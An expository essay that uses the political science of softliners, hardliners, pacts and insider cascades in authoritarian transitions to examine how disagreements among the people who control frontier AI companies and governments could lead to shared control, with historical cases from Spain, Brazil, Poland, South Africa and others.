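# Splits inside AI companies and governments, compared with softliners and hardliners in authoritarian regimes

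## What are softliners and hardliners, and why are splits between them said to matter?

Political scientists divide the people who run an authoritarian regime into hardliners and softliners. Hardliners want to keep power closed to outsiders, by repression if necessary, while softliners conclude, from conviction or self-interest, that the regime must open up. The terms come from the study of how dictatorships in Southern Europe and Latin America ended in the 1970s and 1980s. Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter gave the best-known account of them in a short book, *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), where they argued that authoritarian rule begins to open when the rulers divide.

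A small number of people also control the most capable AI systems, and some of them disagree about how much say anyone else should have. Judging whether such disagreements could lead to shared control, as divisions among generals sometimes did, first requires knowing what O'Donnell and Schmitter meant by "softliners" and "hardliners."

### The problem O'Donnell and Schmitter faced

The book grew out of a project that met between 1979 and 1981 at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington. Portugal and Greece had recently become democracies and Spain was becoming one, but military dictatorships still ruled much of Latin America.

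The leading theories of the day implied that people living under those dictatorships could do little to end them. Barrington Moore had traced democracy and dictatorship to the agrarian class structure of a couple of centuries earlier, and Seymour Martin Lipset had held that a country must modernize before it can become democratic. Adam Przeworski, a Polish political scientist who joined the project, recalled its first meeting in *Democratization Revisited*, a talk published by the US Social Science Research Council. About 40 scholars attended, and nobody mentioned Moore or Lipset. The participants, many of them committed opponents of the dictatorships, wanted to know what movements could do to bring a regime down without waiting for the right conditions.

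O'Donnell and Schmitter concentrated on the transition, which they defined as the interval between one political regime and the next. They argued that the rules of politics are in dispute during that interval, and that hurried choices by particular people can matter more than economic or social structure. They did not claim to have a theory to test. Later statistical work gives some support to their doubts about structural explanations. Przeworski reported that all the economic and cultural variables he could assemble predicted only two of the 49 collapses of dictatorships between 1950 and 1990. This does not prove that the choices of insiders explain the collapses, but it is a reason to study how insiders behave.

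### Hardliners and softliners

Softliners and hardliners both belong to the group that controls a regime. Their disagreement starts from a weakness that O'Donnell and Schmitter saw in nearly all dictatorships after 1945. Most of these regimes could justify themselves only as temporary, because they practiced repression while promising democracy at some later date. Fascist governments between the wars, by contrast, could present themselves as a permanent answer to political disorder.

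Hardliners believe that authoritarian rule can and should continue, either without any democratic forms or behind a facade of them. Some are opportunists who want to keep their posts and their share of the spoils, and a successor government could in principle buy them out. The core hardliners are more difficult to win over because they regard democracy as a disease and believe they have a mission to keep it out of political life. They are likely to go on plotting coups even after a democracy is in place.

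O'Donnell and Schmitter wrote that softliners may be impossible to tell apart from hardliners in a regime's early phase, equally ready to use repression and to tolerate abuses by the security agencies. They change, without necessarily regretting what they did, as they become more aware that the regime they helped create will need some form of electoral legitimacy in the foreseeable future and can't wait too long to restore certain freedoms.

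Softliners also disagree among themselves about how far to go, though few set out to hand over power. Some have got what they wanted from the regime and are ready to return to private life. Others want only a limited opening that protects their jobs, and others hope to win office in future elections.

Softliners also tend to win the argument too late. Rulers could best control a political opening while the economy is growing and the opposition is weak, since they might then win votes on their record. But softliners are least persuasive in those years, because their colleagues see no reason to risk what is working. By the time trouble has made their case more persuasive, the rulers have less to bargain with.

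### Why a split matters

O'Donnell and Schmitter's central claim in the book is that every transition begins as the direct or indirect consequence of important divisions within the regime, chiefly the one between hardliners and softliners. The idea was present early in the project. According to Middlebrook's *Prospects for Democracy*, the Brazilian sociologist Fernando Henrique Cardoso argued at the project's 1979 workshop that his country's first steps toward an opening came from opposition inside the ruling coalition, not from pressure from below.

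Splits are said to matter because opponents alone cannot force a transition on a regime that remains united and is able and willing to use force. Softliners exploit this at first by offering a modest opening and warning that the old order will return if the opposition asks for more. The warning becomes less credible as the opening proceeds, because hardliners who wanted to restore the old order would have to overthrow the softliners too. They would also need armed forces united enough for a severe crackdown, and they lack that unity while softliners hold senior posts. Softliners and moderate opponents therefore come to share an interest in preventing a coup, even while they continue to fight over other issues.

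The words "direct or indirect" make the claim broad. In some countries, a strong opposition helped persuade part of the ruling group that it had to open up. O'Donnell and Schmitter count these cases as support for their thesis, along with those in which the rulers moved first. The claim is safest if read as saying that a split is a necessary step, since it does not establish that the split was the original cause.

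In this report, a split is an open or known division among rulers over whether to share power. A fight over strategy or personalities does not count, even if somebody loses a job. Mainwaring (1989), in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, gives the example of nationalists inside a regime who oppose its free-market policy but do not want to end authoritarian rule. Their quarrel may weaken the regime and give opponents an opportunity, and softliners may appear only afterwards. Przeworski used a different threshold in *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, an early paper for the project, where he wrote that a regime begins to crack when some of its members seek support from groups it has excluded.

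Softliners who look for support outside the regime will find three kinds of opponents in O'Donnell's account: opportunists, who once backed the regime and now hope to gain from leaving it; moderates, who will bargain with softliners; and maximalists, or radicals, who will not negotiate anything with the regime. Przeworski added that hardliners and maximalists are both insensitive to risk, while softliners and moderates try to avoid it, which helps explain why softliners and moderates can reach an agreement.

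How much the wider public contributes is less settled, and O'Donnell and Schmitter themselves disagreed about it. *Guillermo O'Donnell's 'Thoughtful Wishing' about Democracy and Regime Change* (Biekart, 2015) reports that O'Donnell saw mass mobilization as critical for pushing an opening further than softliners wanted. Schmitter gave it a more limited role.

### Liberalization and democratization

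An opening can take two forms, liberalization and democratization. Under liberalization, rulers grant rights or consult citizens but keep the final decision. O'Donnell and Schmitter had in mind protections for individuals, such as a fair trial, private correspondence and freedom of speech, and protections for groups, such as the freedom to associate and to dissent collectively without punishment. Democratization goes further, giving citizens an equal part in collective choices and making those who carry out the choices accountable to them.

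Rulers can liberalize without democratizing, and often prefer to. Granting some freedoms relieves pressure and brings them information and support without changing the structure of authority. O'Donnell and Schmitter called the result a *dictablanda*, a play on *dictadura* ("dictatorship") that replaces *dura* ("hard") with *blanda* ("soft"). These freedoms are precarious because the government that grants them can withdraw them.

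They can still have large effects. Once a few people have used a new right in public and escaped punishment, others are more likely to try. If the practice does not threaten the rulers too obviously, it tends to become established and harder to abolish. O'Donnell and Schmitter therefore dated the start of a transition from the moment when rulers, or some fraction of them, announce a significant extension of rights "and are believed", so an announcement that changes nobody's behavior does not count. A transition can end in democracy, a return to authoritarian rule, or revolution.

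### What a pact exchanges

Some transitions involve a pact, a negotiated agreement in which rulers give up some power in return for guarantees. Each side agrees to forgo or limit the harm it could do to the other. O'Donnell and Schmitter did not think pacts were necessary, but they believed that where a pact is possible, it improves the chances of a lasting democracy. Pacts usually arise from a standoff in which neither side can do without the other or impose its own solution.

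Huntington found in *How Countries Democratize* (1991) that military leaders giving up power almost always set two conditions. They wanted no prosecution or other retaliation for what officers had done in power, and they wanted the autonomy of the armed forces respected. Whether they got these terms depended on their strength at the time.

Suppose a junta cannot end a general strike and the strikers cannot defeat the army. The generals agree to hold free elections within a year and accept the result. In exchange, the opposition leaders agree to call off the strike, bring no charges against officers and leave military promotions alone for ten years. Each side has given up something it could have used against the other. If the generals had only raised wages and released some prisoners, they would have made a concession, which is a policy change that leaders make and can reverse.

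O'Donnell and Schmitter acknowledged that a few leaders negotiate pacts, often in secret, and agree to keep certain questions away from the public. Przeworski argued that under democracy nobody can guarantee a particular outcome, such as a maximum tax rate, because a later majority may vote for something else. The parties to a pact can therefore agree only on institutions that make some outcomes more likely than others. Sweden's conservatives did this in the reforms of 1902 to 1907, when they accepted a wider suffrage and sought proportional representation as protection against being outvoted.

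### Who controls frontier AI

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Executives make most of the important day-to-day decisions, including what to train, how to test it and when to release it. A board of directors can normally replace the chief executive, and the directors are in turn chosen by shareholders, a parent company or, in some AI companies, a nonprofit or a group of trustees. Large investors have influence beyond their votes because training the next model takes a great deal of money and computing power, and some investors supply both. Governments can regulate developers, restrict the sale of chips and buy AI for their own agencies and armed forces. Within a government, too, a fairly small group of officials may decide AI policy. AI companies and governments therefore have several ruling groups,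 which partly depend on one another.

Those who want this control shared usually start by arguing that if a powerful model puts people out of work, helps a criminal or escapes its developer's control, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision to build it. They also worry that a company or government with far better AI than everyone else might free itself from the courts, voters and competitors that now restrain it. Finally, they argue that leaders in a race are poor judges of their own risks and need someone independent to check them.

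However, shared control can slow urgent decisions, expose secrets and make it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Some people who accept the need for outside control think it should come from elected governments through law, not from employees or trustees who are not accountable to voters.

### A scale for judging outcomes

Insiders here are members of a ruling group or people whose work or consent it needs, so an AI company's engineers count as well as its directors. The four outcomes below, in ascending order, are a way to compare how insiders' protests end. The examples are hypothetical, and in each one staff at an AI company object that its leaders alone decide when a new model is safe to release.

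| Outcome | What changes | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Leaders carry on as before. | The company releases the model on the planned date, under the usual rules. |
| Concession | Leaders change a policy but can change it back. | The chief executive delays the release by two months for more tests and promises nothing about the next model. |
| Procedural right | People gain a protected way to speak, learn or object, but leaders keep the final decision. | A binding contract lets any employee report safety concerns to a regulator without risk of dismissal. |
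| Power-sharing | Leaders make an enforceable transfer of decision rights to people they do not control. | A new clause in the company's charter requires approval of each release by an independent panel. The leaders cannot appoint or remove its members, and a court can enforce the clause. |

The third outcome corresponds roughly to liberalization. The fourth resembles democratization only in that it takes a decision out of the leaders' sole control. An expert panel with a veto over releases, for example, would share power without being democratic.

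Whether a change is a concession or a sharing of power depends less on its name than on who can reverse it, who can enforce it and who chooses the people in charge of it. A "right to warn" is a concession if the chief executive can abolish it with a memo. A safety committee that the chief executive appoints does not share power, however impressive its members. Nor does an independent committee if the company may ignore its advice.

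The scale measures how far control has moved, not how much good this has done. A two-month delay might prevent a disaster, and a panel with a veto might use it badly. A case's place on the scale can also change over time. A right to speak out may become so routine that leaders dare not remove it, much as O'Donnell and Schmitter observed of liberalized regimes. Leaders may also withdraw it quietly once the people who demanded it have left.

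## When does a split lead to shared power, and when does it collapse?

A split that begins with a modest opening can end in a crackdown, in a few freedoms that the rulers later withdraw, or in a real transfer of control. Political scientists have tried to explain these different outcomes with game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Their models leave out a great deal, but they make it easier to see what a real transfer of control requires.

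### The liberalization game

Przeworski (1991), in *Transitions to democracy*, a chapter of his book *Democracy and the Market*, described the problem of transition as getting to democracy when some people can kill you for trying and others, who control production, can starve you. His liberalization game has three moves:

1. Softliners either leave the dictatorship as it is or open it. Opening means offering some excluded groups a limited part in public life in exchange for their support.
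2. If softliners open, those groups either accept the limited part or organize independently and press for more. Acceptance produces a broadened dictatorship, with more participants and the same people in charge.
3. If the groups organize, softliners either repress them or accept a transition. Repression may succeed, which leaves a harsher dictatorship, or fail and set off an insurrection.

Softliners like the broadened dictatorship best. Outsiders would most like a transition but prefer a broadened dictatorship to the old one. The result then depends on how softliners rank a transition. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that everybody knows everybody else's preferences and that repression would work.

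| What softliners prefer, from best to worst | What happens |
|---|---|
| Broadened dictatorship, status quo, successful repression, transition, insurrection | Outsiders know that organizing would bring repression, so they accept the limited opening. The dictatorship broadens and survives. |
| Broadened dictatorship, status quo, transition, successful repression, insurrection | Outsiders know that softliners would give way, so they would organize. Softliners foresee this and never open. |
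| Broadened dictatorship, transition, status quo, successful repression, insurrection | Softliners open, outsiders organize and a transition follows, unless hardliners see it coming and stop it. |

In his talk for the SSRC, Przeworski used a simpler version in which repression just restores the status quo, and concluded that "if everybody knows everything, transition never occurs." Transitions do occur, so somebody must be hiding something or be mistaken.

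A softliner who would accept a transition has good reason to hide it. She needs the hardliners' consent to open up the regime, and she gets it by assuring them that she will crack down if outsiders go too far. She can't tell the outsiders otherwise without the hardliners hearing of it, so the outsiders have to guess whom they face. Crescenzi (1999), in *Violence and Uncertainty in Transitions*, modeled an opposition that does not know whether hardliners or softliners control the regime. The opposition has to treat the opening itself as a signal, which may or may not be informative.

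Rulers also misjudge their position. Przeworski observed that dictators tend to think they can loosen control a little and then tighten it again, and that once they agree to hold elections, they expect to win. Just before Poland's 1989 election, a reformed communist assured him that the party would win more than half of the contested senate seats, but it won none. Mainwaring suggested that rulers make such errors because many of them mistake the silence they have imposed on society for support.

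### How an opening gets out of hand

A misjudgment can produce a transition. Suppose, for illustration, that softliners value a broadened dictatorship at 5, the status quo at 4, successful repression at 3, a transition at 2 and an insurrection at 0. They prefer the status quo to successful repression because calling in the troops would leave them dependent on the officers who led the repression.

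Let *p* be the chance that repression succeeds. Success is worth 3 and failure is worth 0, so repression is worth 3*p* on average. Accepting a transition is worth 2, so repression is the better choice only if *p* is greater than two thirds.

At first, softliners put *p* at 80 percent, which makes repression worth 2.4. They expect outsiders to realize that softliners would use force, and so to settle for the limited opening, but outsiders might not. If *a* is the chance that outsiders accept, opening is worth 5*a* + 2.4(1 − *a*), so softliners choose it over the status quo only if they think *a* is above about 62 percent.

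Then a new trade union signs up half the dockworkers, two marches pass without bloodshed, and a garrison commander admits that his conscripts might not fire. Softliners now put *p* at 50 percent, so repression is worth 1.5 to them and they accept the transition, which is worth 2. This is less than the 4 they started with, and they would not have opened the regime if they had foreseen it. Nobody planned the result, but each decision made sense given what people knew at the time.

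The estimate falls partly because outsiders have organized, and an organized movement is harder to crush than scattered individuals. Trying to crush it may also backfire. Schmitter argued in *Speculations About the Prospective Demise of Authoritarian Regimes and Its Possible Consequences* that rulers use violence inefficiently and weaken themselves when they misjudge their own strength or that of their opponents.

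But if the estimate stays at 80 percent, softliners will choose repression, and outsiders who took them for secret democrats will suffer for the mistake. *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule and the Problem of Violence* (Zielinski 1999) traced violence to miscommunication within the government rather than to an opposition that refuses to compromise. In Zielinski's model, the reformers know more than the opposition about how much change the army will tolerate. An opposition leader who hears a softliner warn of a coup therefore can't easily tell whether the danger is real or the warning is a bargaining tactic.

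Przeworski concluded that liberalization is unstable, because a regime that permits independent organizations must eventually crush them or collapse. Hermansson (1992), in *Democratization of Eastern Europe*, restated the argument as a game in which rulers and outsiders choose at the same time, and found no stable outcome, because one side would always gain by changing course. If the rulers choose first, they keep the regime closed, because they expect outsiders to exploit any opening. If outsiders could first commit to a limited role, the rulers would open the regime and both sides would be better off, but Hermansson considered such an agreement unrealistic.

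### Why softliners often stay with the hardliners

Przeworski's second game adds the softliners' need for an ally, which the liberalization game leaves out. Softliners, whom he called reformers, can side with the hardliners or with the opposition's moderates. The moderates can side with the softliners or with the radicals, who reject any deal with the regime. Each cell below gives the softliners' ranking of the outcome first and the moderates' second, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

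| | Moderates side with radicals | Moderates side with softliners |
|---|---|---|
| Softliners side with hardliners | The dictatorship survives unchanged (2, 1) | The dictatorship survives but makes concessions (4, 2) |
| Softliners side with moderates | Democracy without guarantees (1, 4) | Democracy with guarantees (3, 3) |

Softliners do better by siding with the hardliners, whatever the moderates do. Their payoff is 2 instead of 1 if the moderates join the radicals, and 4 instead of 3 if the moderates seek a deal. The moderates can predict this, so they accept the concessions, which they prefer to outright defeat. The regime stays in place but becomes slightly less harsh.

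These rankings describe softliners who have no party and few voters, and whose influence comes only from the posts they hold. They would have little influence even in a democracy that guaranteed their safety. They can use the opposition's overtures to improve their standing within the regime, but they would be foolish to leave it.

Suppose instead that softliners could expect to win a useful share of seats if the rules gave them some protection. They would rank democracy with guarantees first (4) and the dictatorship with concessions second (3), and would join the moderates if they could trust them to keep the guarantees. But the moderates still rank democracy without guarantees highest. Once softliners have broken with the hardliners, the moderates gain by allying with the radicals and dropping the guarantees, which gives softliners their worst outcome. Softliners who foresee this will stay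 with the hardliners despite their own popularity.

The alliance holds only if the moderates also prefer a democracy with guarantees. Wikisum's *Przeworski*, an archived set of graduate students' notes on the book, describes two ways the incentives could change. The radicals might accept a limited democracy for now and pursue the rest of their program within it. Or the moderates might come to fear the radicals more than the softliners, and agree to protections such as an army free of civilian control. If the moderates come to prefer a democracy with guarantees to one without them, neither they nor the softliners can gain by changing allies. Repeated play could also sustain a limited deal, since each side could punish a betrayal in the next round, but countries seldom repeat a transition.

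Hermansson drew a stronger conclusion, that democracy requires convinced democrats. He defined four types of actor by how they rank compromise, confrontation, domination and submission, and examined all 16 pairings. He inferred his conclusion from the finding that compromise was stable only when both sides ranked it first. He applied it to repeated games too, where he likened players who cooperate as long as the other side does to people who prefer democracy but will defend it. His analysis supports the point about rankings, but it does not show why people hold them. A general who expects to win the presidency may rank a negotiated democracy first without believing in democracy.

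### Why each side doubts the other's promises

A guarantee is useful only if the people it protects believe it will last. They have reason to doubt it when both sides would gain from a deal but know that at least one of them will later have a reason to break it. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Outsiders worry that rulers will break their promises once the pressure is off. A government facing a general strike may promise elections next year. By then the strikers will have gone back to work, their strike fund will be empty, and the government may feel strong enough to cancel. This problem is central to *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), in which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that rulers facing a temporary threat of revolt sometimes share power by extending the vote, because nobody would believe a promise of better policies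 alone. The vote lets people defend their gains after the crowds have dispersed.

Softliners have the opposite worry, that a new majority will break the agreement. Suppose remaining in power is worth 6 to a general, retirement with an amnesty is worth 8, and prison is worth 0. He will sign only if he thinks the amnesty has a better than 75 percent chance of surviving. According to Wikisum's notes, a more democratic new system gives the army a stronger reason to stage a coup at once, because voters can more easily undo the guarantee.

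Constitutional guarantees may not be enough to reassure the old elite. Fearon and Francois (2026) analyzed transitions led by elites, using Myanmar as their case. In their account, autocrats have reasons to open up, since dictatorship risks violent rebellion and deters aid and trade, but they fear that fair elections would marginalize them. Fearon and Francois argued that formal vetoes alone do not remove this fear, and that the elite's protection comes from practical control of sources of income that the opposition can't seize just by changing the law. They therefore regard "democratic transitions" from the top as a form of power-sharing, which may become a secure democracy as the army's ability to threaten a coup declines.

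The same reasoning should apply to outsiders, who also need something that the other side can't take away with a signature. A union that can strike again next year is better protected than one with only a signed promise. The drawback is that each side can still hurt the other, and so keeps some ability to wreck the agreement.

Institutions can partly solve the problem. Przeworski compared them to the height of a basketball hoop, which affects the margin when seven-foot players meet six-foot players, but not who wins. Voting rules, courts and bargaining laws work in a similar way, and he thought they could protect basic interests very effectively. Sutter's *The Transition from Authoritarian Rule* (2000) found that a deal is easier if the regime makes an early and final decision to hold elections, which it can do by handing that decision to softliners. It also found that relaxing repression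 may weaken a regime in a way that blocks a settlement, so a weaker regime is not always easier to negotiate with.

Some rulers object to uncertainty itself, whatever the terms. In *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, Przeworski described a 1965 experiment in which Polish voters could replace the official candidates for the lowest tier of rural councils. The winners had almost the same party affiliations as the candidates they replaced, and nothing suggested hostility to the regime, but the leadership still found the experiment intolerable. Officials who believe they know the correct policy see no sense in a procedure that might select a different one, so better guarantees will not win them over.

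### Why insiders move together or not at all

The discussion so far has treated softliners as a single player, but each of them must decide whether to come forward, and moving early is dangerous. Przeworski analyzed this choice in the same paper. In a hypothetical junta of nine generals, any five can force an opening. A general who moves with only three others faces ruin, while one who moves with four others joins the winning side. Staying quiet isn't safe either, because a general who holds back while five colleagues move will be among the losers. His best choice may depend less on what he thinks of dictatorship than on what he expects the other eight to do, so the generals' behavior can change within a week even if their interests have stayed the same for years.

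For this reason, Przeworski suggested that several supposed causes of transitions work as signals. The approaching death of a regime's founder, an economic crisis, mass unrest, strong foreign pressure or a rumor gives every insider reason to think that others are about to move.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the process more generally in 1978 with a model of thresholds. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will join in. In a group of ten people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the person with a threshold of 0 protests first. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten are protesting.

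If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, the first person protests, nobody joins, and the protest ends with one participant. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, so the two groups would look almost identical in a survey. But an observer who saw only how many people protested might well conclude that the first group was full of rebels and the second full of loyalists.

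Adding an eleventh person who protests unconditionally reverses the result in the stalled group. Two people are now protesting, so the two with thresholds of 2 join, and then the rest follow. Hermansson used thresholds to explain why the 1989 demonstrations in Leipzig kept growing and surprised many of the demonstrators. A modest drop in the risks of protesting would have lowered most people's thresholds slightly, which could have been enough to turn the country's small core of dissidents into a mass opposition.

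The economist Timur Kuran explained why such changes are so hard to predict. People living under a repressive government often hide what they think, which he called preference falsification. Each of them sees apparent support all around and underestimates how many others are pretending. Nobody knows the distribution of thresholds. A regime may look secure until shortly before it falls, and afterwards its fall may seem inevitable because people now admit that they opposed it.

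Leaders can use this uncertainty by punishing the first person to speak, keeping dissenters from learning how many they are, or making dissent riskier for the two or three people whose example would matter most. Organizers can try to protect early dissenters, for example by keeping a petition secret until it has 100 signatures so that the first signers don't stand alone.

Whether a split leads to shared power depends partly on whether insiders demand it. A cascade can bring many of them into a protest, and their numbers give them leverage, but they may use it to seek a different leader or a better policy instead. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's staff used theirs to demand the return of their chief executive.

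### Leaving, speaking up and staying

Unhappy insiders can also leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit (leaving an organization) from voice (trying to change it from within). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

Being able to leave can give dissenters more influence, because leaders listen more carefully to someone whose departure would hurt them. This works only if the threat to leave is believable and the person is hard to replace. Hirschman pointed to officials in the Johnson administration who doubted the Vietnam War but would not resign in public protest. Their colleagues gave them a recognized role as in-house dissenters, knew in advance what they would argue, and could easily discount it.

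Actual departures are more likely to weaken voice. The people who care most about an organization's failings are often the first to leave, and they are also the most likely to have fought for change. Hirschman noted that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their critics to go into exile for this reason. In the threshold example, a single departure can prevent the whole protest. If the person with a threshold of 0 resigns before it starts, the other nine all wait for somebody else to act.

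This need not happen if those who leave can still influence those who stay. A former insider may publish what she knows, testify to a legislature or set up a rival organization, and her resignation may prompt others who were waiting for a signal to act. Hirschman later concluded that exit and voice had reinforced each other in East Germany in 1989, when the flight of thousands of citizens encouraged others to demonstrate at home. But someone who has left can no longer refuse to carry out an order, so she has no leverage left unless her departure persuades people who can still refuse.

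### The conditions for sharing power

Together, the models imply six conditions for a split to lead to shared power. These conditions are not a tested law, and a lucky mistake can make up for a missing one.

1. Refusal must be costly. Leaders have to expect that carrying on alone, or suppressing the people who object, will leave them worse off than giving up some control. In the liberalization game this happens when the chance of successful repression falls below two thirds.
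2. Softliners need a future outside the existing arrangement. If their influence comes entirely from their posts, they will use the threat of an opening to improve their position and then side with the hardliners.
3. There must be somebody to make a deal with. Outsiders need enough organization to be worth bargaining with, and moderates who would honor a guarantee even when they could get away with breaking it.
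4. Enough insiders must expect one another to move. Private agreement does little if each person believes that he or she would be alone.
5. The insiders must demand a share in decisions. A group that wants a particular policy or a particular leader can win completely and leave control where it was.
6. The leverage must outlast the crisis, or the agreement must put it in the hands of someone the leaders do not control, such as a court, an elected body or an organization with its own income.

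Leaders who face the first four conditions have reason to concede something. If the fifth is missing, they can settle by changing a policy or replacing a colleague. If only the sixth is missing, they can agree to share power, then take it back once the insiders who forced the agreement have left, lost their posts or returned to work.

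## Does history bear out the claim that splits open regimes?

O'Donnell and Schmitter drew their claim about splits from Southern Europe and Latin America. Other scholars have since tested it against dictatorships worldwide, and it fits military governments much better than other kinds. These comparisons include little information about what softliners controlled when they acted, so this section begins with a few individual countries.

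### Four openings

Francisco Franco, who had ruled Spain since the civil war, filled its institutions with hardliners and boasted that everything was "tied up, and well tied". Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, found that he made two mistakes. He chose a successor, Prince Juan Carlos, who wanted to save the monarchy and thought it needed modern political institutions. He also let an ambitious official, Adolfo Suárez, rise through the ranks. Franco died in November 1975, and the new king made Suárez prime minister the following July.

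The hardliners still had most of the generals and many seats in the Cortes, Franco's parliament. Suárez worked within Franco's own laws. In November 1976 he persuaded the Cortes, by 425 votes to 59, to approve its own replacement by an elected parliament, and 94 percent of those voting in a referendum agreed. He legalized the Communist Party in April 1977, which infuriated the army. The Communists accepted the monarchy and the national flag. Suárez's new party won the election that June. In October parliament passed an amnesty that covered both the regime's opponents and the officials who had persecuted them.

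Brazil's opening took far longer. General Ernesto Geisel became president in 1974, ten years after the army seized power, and began to relax censorship and repression. His opponents commanded troops and ran the interrogation centers. Geisel dismissed the army commander in São Paulo in 1976, after two prisoners died in military custody, and in 1977 he dismissed the army minister, who was gathering hardline support for a bid to succeed him.

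But Geisel meant to keep the final decision. *Modes of Transition and Democratization* (Munck and Leff, 1997) dates Brazil's transition from 1982, not 1974, because until then the generals were only trying to widen support for authoritarian rule. Opposition gains in the 1982 elections forced them to choose between cracking down and letting the process continue. They rejected a huge 1984 campaign for a direct presidential election and insisted on an electoral college. But some of their own politicians defected, and the opposition candidate, Tancredo Neves, won. Neves died before taking office, so his running mate José Sarney, until recently a leader of the pro-military party, became president. Brazilians did not elect a president directly until 1989.

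The military benefited from its patience. A 1979 amnesty protected torturers as well as exiles. According to Munck and Leff, former supporters of the military outnumbered the original opposition leaders in the assembly that wrote the new constitution.

In Poland the opposition mobilized before the regime split. The trade union Solidarity drew in millions of workers in 1980 and 1981, before General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law and drove it underground. New strikes broke out in 1988. Jaruzelski and his interior minister, Czesław Kiszczak, wanted Solidarity to share responsibility for painful economic measures, but much of the Communist Party's Central Committee refused to legalize it. In January 1989 Jaruzelski, Kiszczak, the prime minister and the defense minister threatened to resign together, and the committee gave way.

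The pact of April 1989 legalized Solidarity and let the opposition compete for every seat in a new senate and 35 percent of the lower house. The Communists and their allies kept the rest of the lower house and expected to install Jaruzelski as president. Munck and Leff noted that nobody knew how much change the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, would tolerate, and that this uncertainty strengthened the Communists' bargaining position. Solidarity then won every seat open to it but one. The small parties allied with the Communists changed sides, and in August a Solidarity adviser, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, became prime minister, so the Communists lost most of their power within five months of the pact.

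The most hardline members of South Africa's ruling National Party left in 1982 to form the Conservative Party. In 1989, F. W. de Klerk took over from P. W. Botha, who had suffered a stroke. In February 1990, de Klerk legalized the African National Congress (ANC) and released Nelson Mandela. His government controlled the army, the police and the civil service, while the ANC had the support of most of the population and could call strikes that stopped the economy. When hardliners claimed that de Klerk no longer spoke for white voters, he held a whites-only referendum in March 1992, and 69 percent backed the negotiations.

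The ANC and the National Party agreed on universal suffrage, a bill of rights and a constitutional court. For the first five years, any party with a fifth of the seats could name a deputy president, and any party with a twentieth could join the cabinet. White civil servants kept their jobs and pensions. The ANC won the 1994 election with 63 percent of the vote. The National Party took its guaranteed place in the government and left in 1996.

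In all four countries, the leading softliner either held the highest office or had the backing of the person who did. Geisel could dismiss generals, and Jaruzelski could threaten to resign as party leader. None of the four leading softliners began as a subordinate appealing to a hostile ruler, so these cases are weak evidence of what lower-ranking dissenters can achieve.

### Softliners who lost, and hardliners who overreached

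Even high office may not be enough for a softliner to prevail. Zhao Ziyang was general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party when students occupied Tiananmen Square in the spring of 1989. He wanted to talk to them and withdraw an editorial that had condemned their movement as turmoil. Li Peng, the premier, wanted to suppress the movement. Deng Xiaoping had the final say, though his only top party or state post was chairman of the military commission, and he chose martial law.

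Zhao refused to carry out martial law. Xu Qinxian, a general ordered to send his troops into Beijing, also refused, but his superiors replaced him and the troops went in. The army killed hundreds of people, and perhaps far more, on the night of June 3. The party removed Zhao that month and kept him under house arrest until he died in 2005. It is unclear how much power Zhao would have shared, because in 1989 he was arguing mainly about how to treat the protesters.

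Algeria's president, Chadli Bendjedid, went further than Zhao and also lost. He legalized opposition parties after the army killed hundreds of people during riots in 1988. In the first round of the parliamentary election of December 1991, the Islamic Salvation Front won 188 of the 231 seats decided. Some of its leaders had denounced democracy as un-Islamic, so officers and secular Algerians had reason to doubt there would be another free election. Chadli seemed willing to govern alongside the Front, but the generals made him resign in January 1992 and canceled the second round. The civil war that followed killed more than 100,000 people by most estimates.

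Hardliners can also bring about what they are trying to prevent. In August 1991 the head of the KGB, the Soviet defense and interior ministers and several colleagues detained Gorbachev at his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. They wanted to stop a treaty that would have given the Soviet republics more power and was due to be signed the next day. But they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, who called on soldiers to disobey. An elite KGB unit balked at storming his headquarters, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

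The republics then left much faster than the treaty would have allowed. *Distributive Conflict and Regime Change* (Haggard, Kaufman and Teo, 2016) describes two cases. Armenia's government concluded that it had to break with Moscow as quickly as possible. In Belarus, senior officials appeared to have sided with the plotters, and Communists in the legislature removed those officials and declared independence. The Communists kept most of the power, so this was not much of a democratic opening.

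A failed coup in Spain in 1981 suggests why some of these revolts succeed and others fail. Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, drew on research showing that most Spanish officers would probably have followed the plotters if the king had not immediately telephoned the regional commanders to say he would resist. One plotter's advice for next time was to "cut the King's phone line". Some officers obeyed the king out of loyalty, while others took his call as a sign of what their colleagues would do and wanted to end up on the same side.

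Officers in Madrid and Moscow received opposite orders from two people who each had a claim to their obedience, while officers in Beijing received orders from only one such person once Deng had decided.

### The army is not a single insider

The political scientist Alfred Stepan, who studied Brazil's military for decades, argued in *Rethinking Military Politics* (1988) that a military in power consists of three groups. The military as government is the officers who hold political office. The military as institution is the rest of the officer corps, who care about promotions, budgets and the chain of command, and who will remain after the government has gone. The security community runs domestic intelligence and the fight against internal enemies.

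The security services often had the most to fear from an opening. Their members had done much of the torturing, so they risked exposure by a free press and prosecution by independent courts. Their budgets and their freedom from ordinary discipline also depended on a threat that a more open government might declare over. Unlike infantry officers, interrogators had no regular military post to return to.

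Stepan argued that Brazil's security services had grown independent enough to alarm the ruling generals. Geisel's chief adviser, Golbery do Couto e Silva, had founded the national intelligence service and came to regard it as a monster. He and Geisel therefore had a reason to liberalize that had little to do with democracy. Newspapers, bishops and lawyers could help them restrain officers they could not fully control. In 1981 two members of an army intelligence unit tried to bomb a concert in Rio de Janeiro, but the bomb went off in their car.

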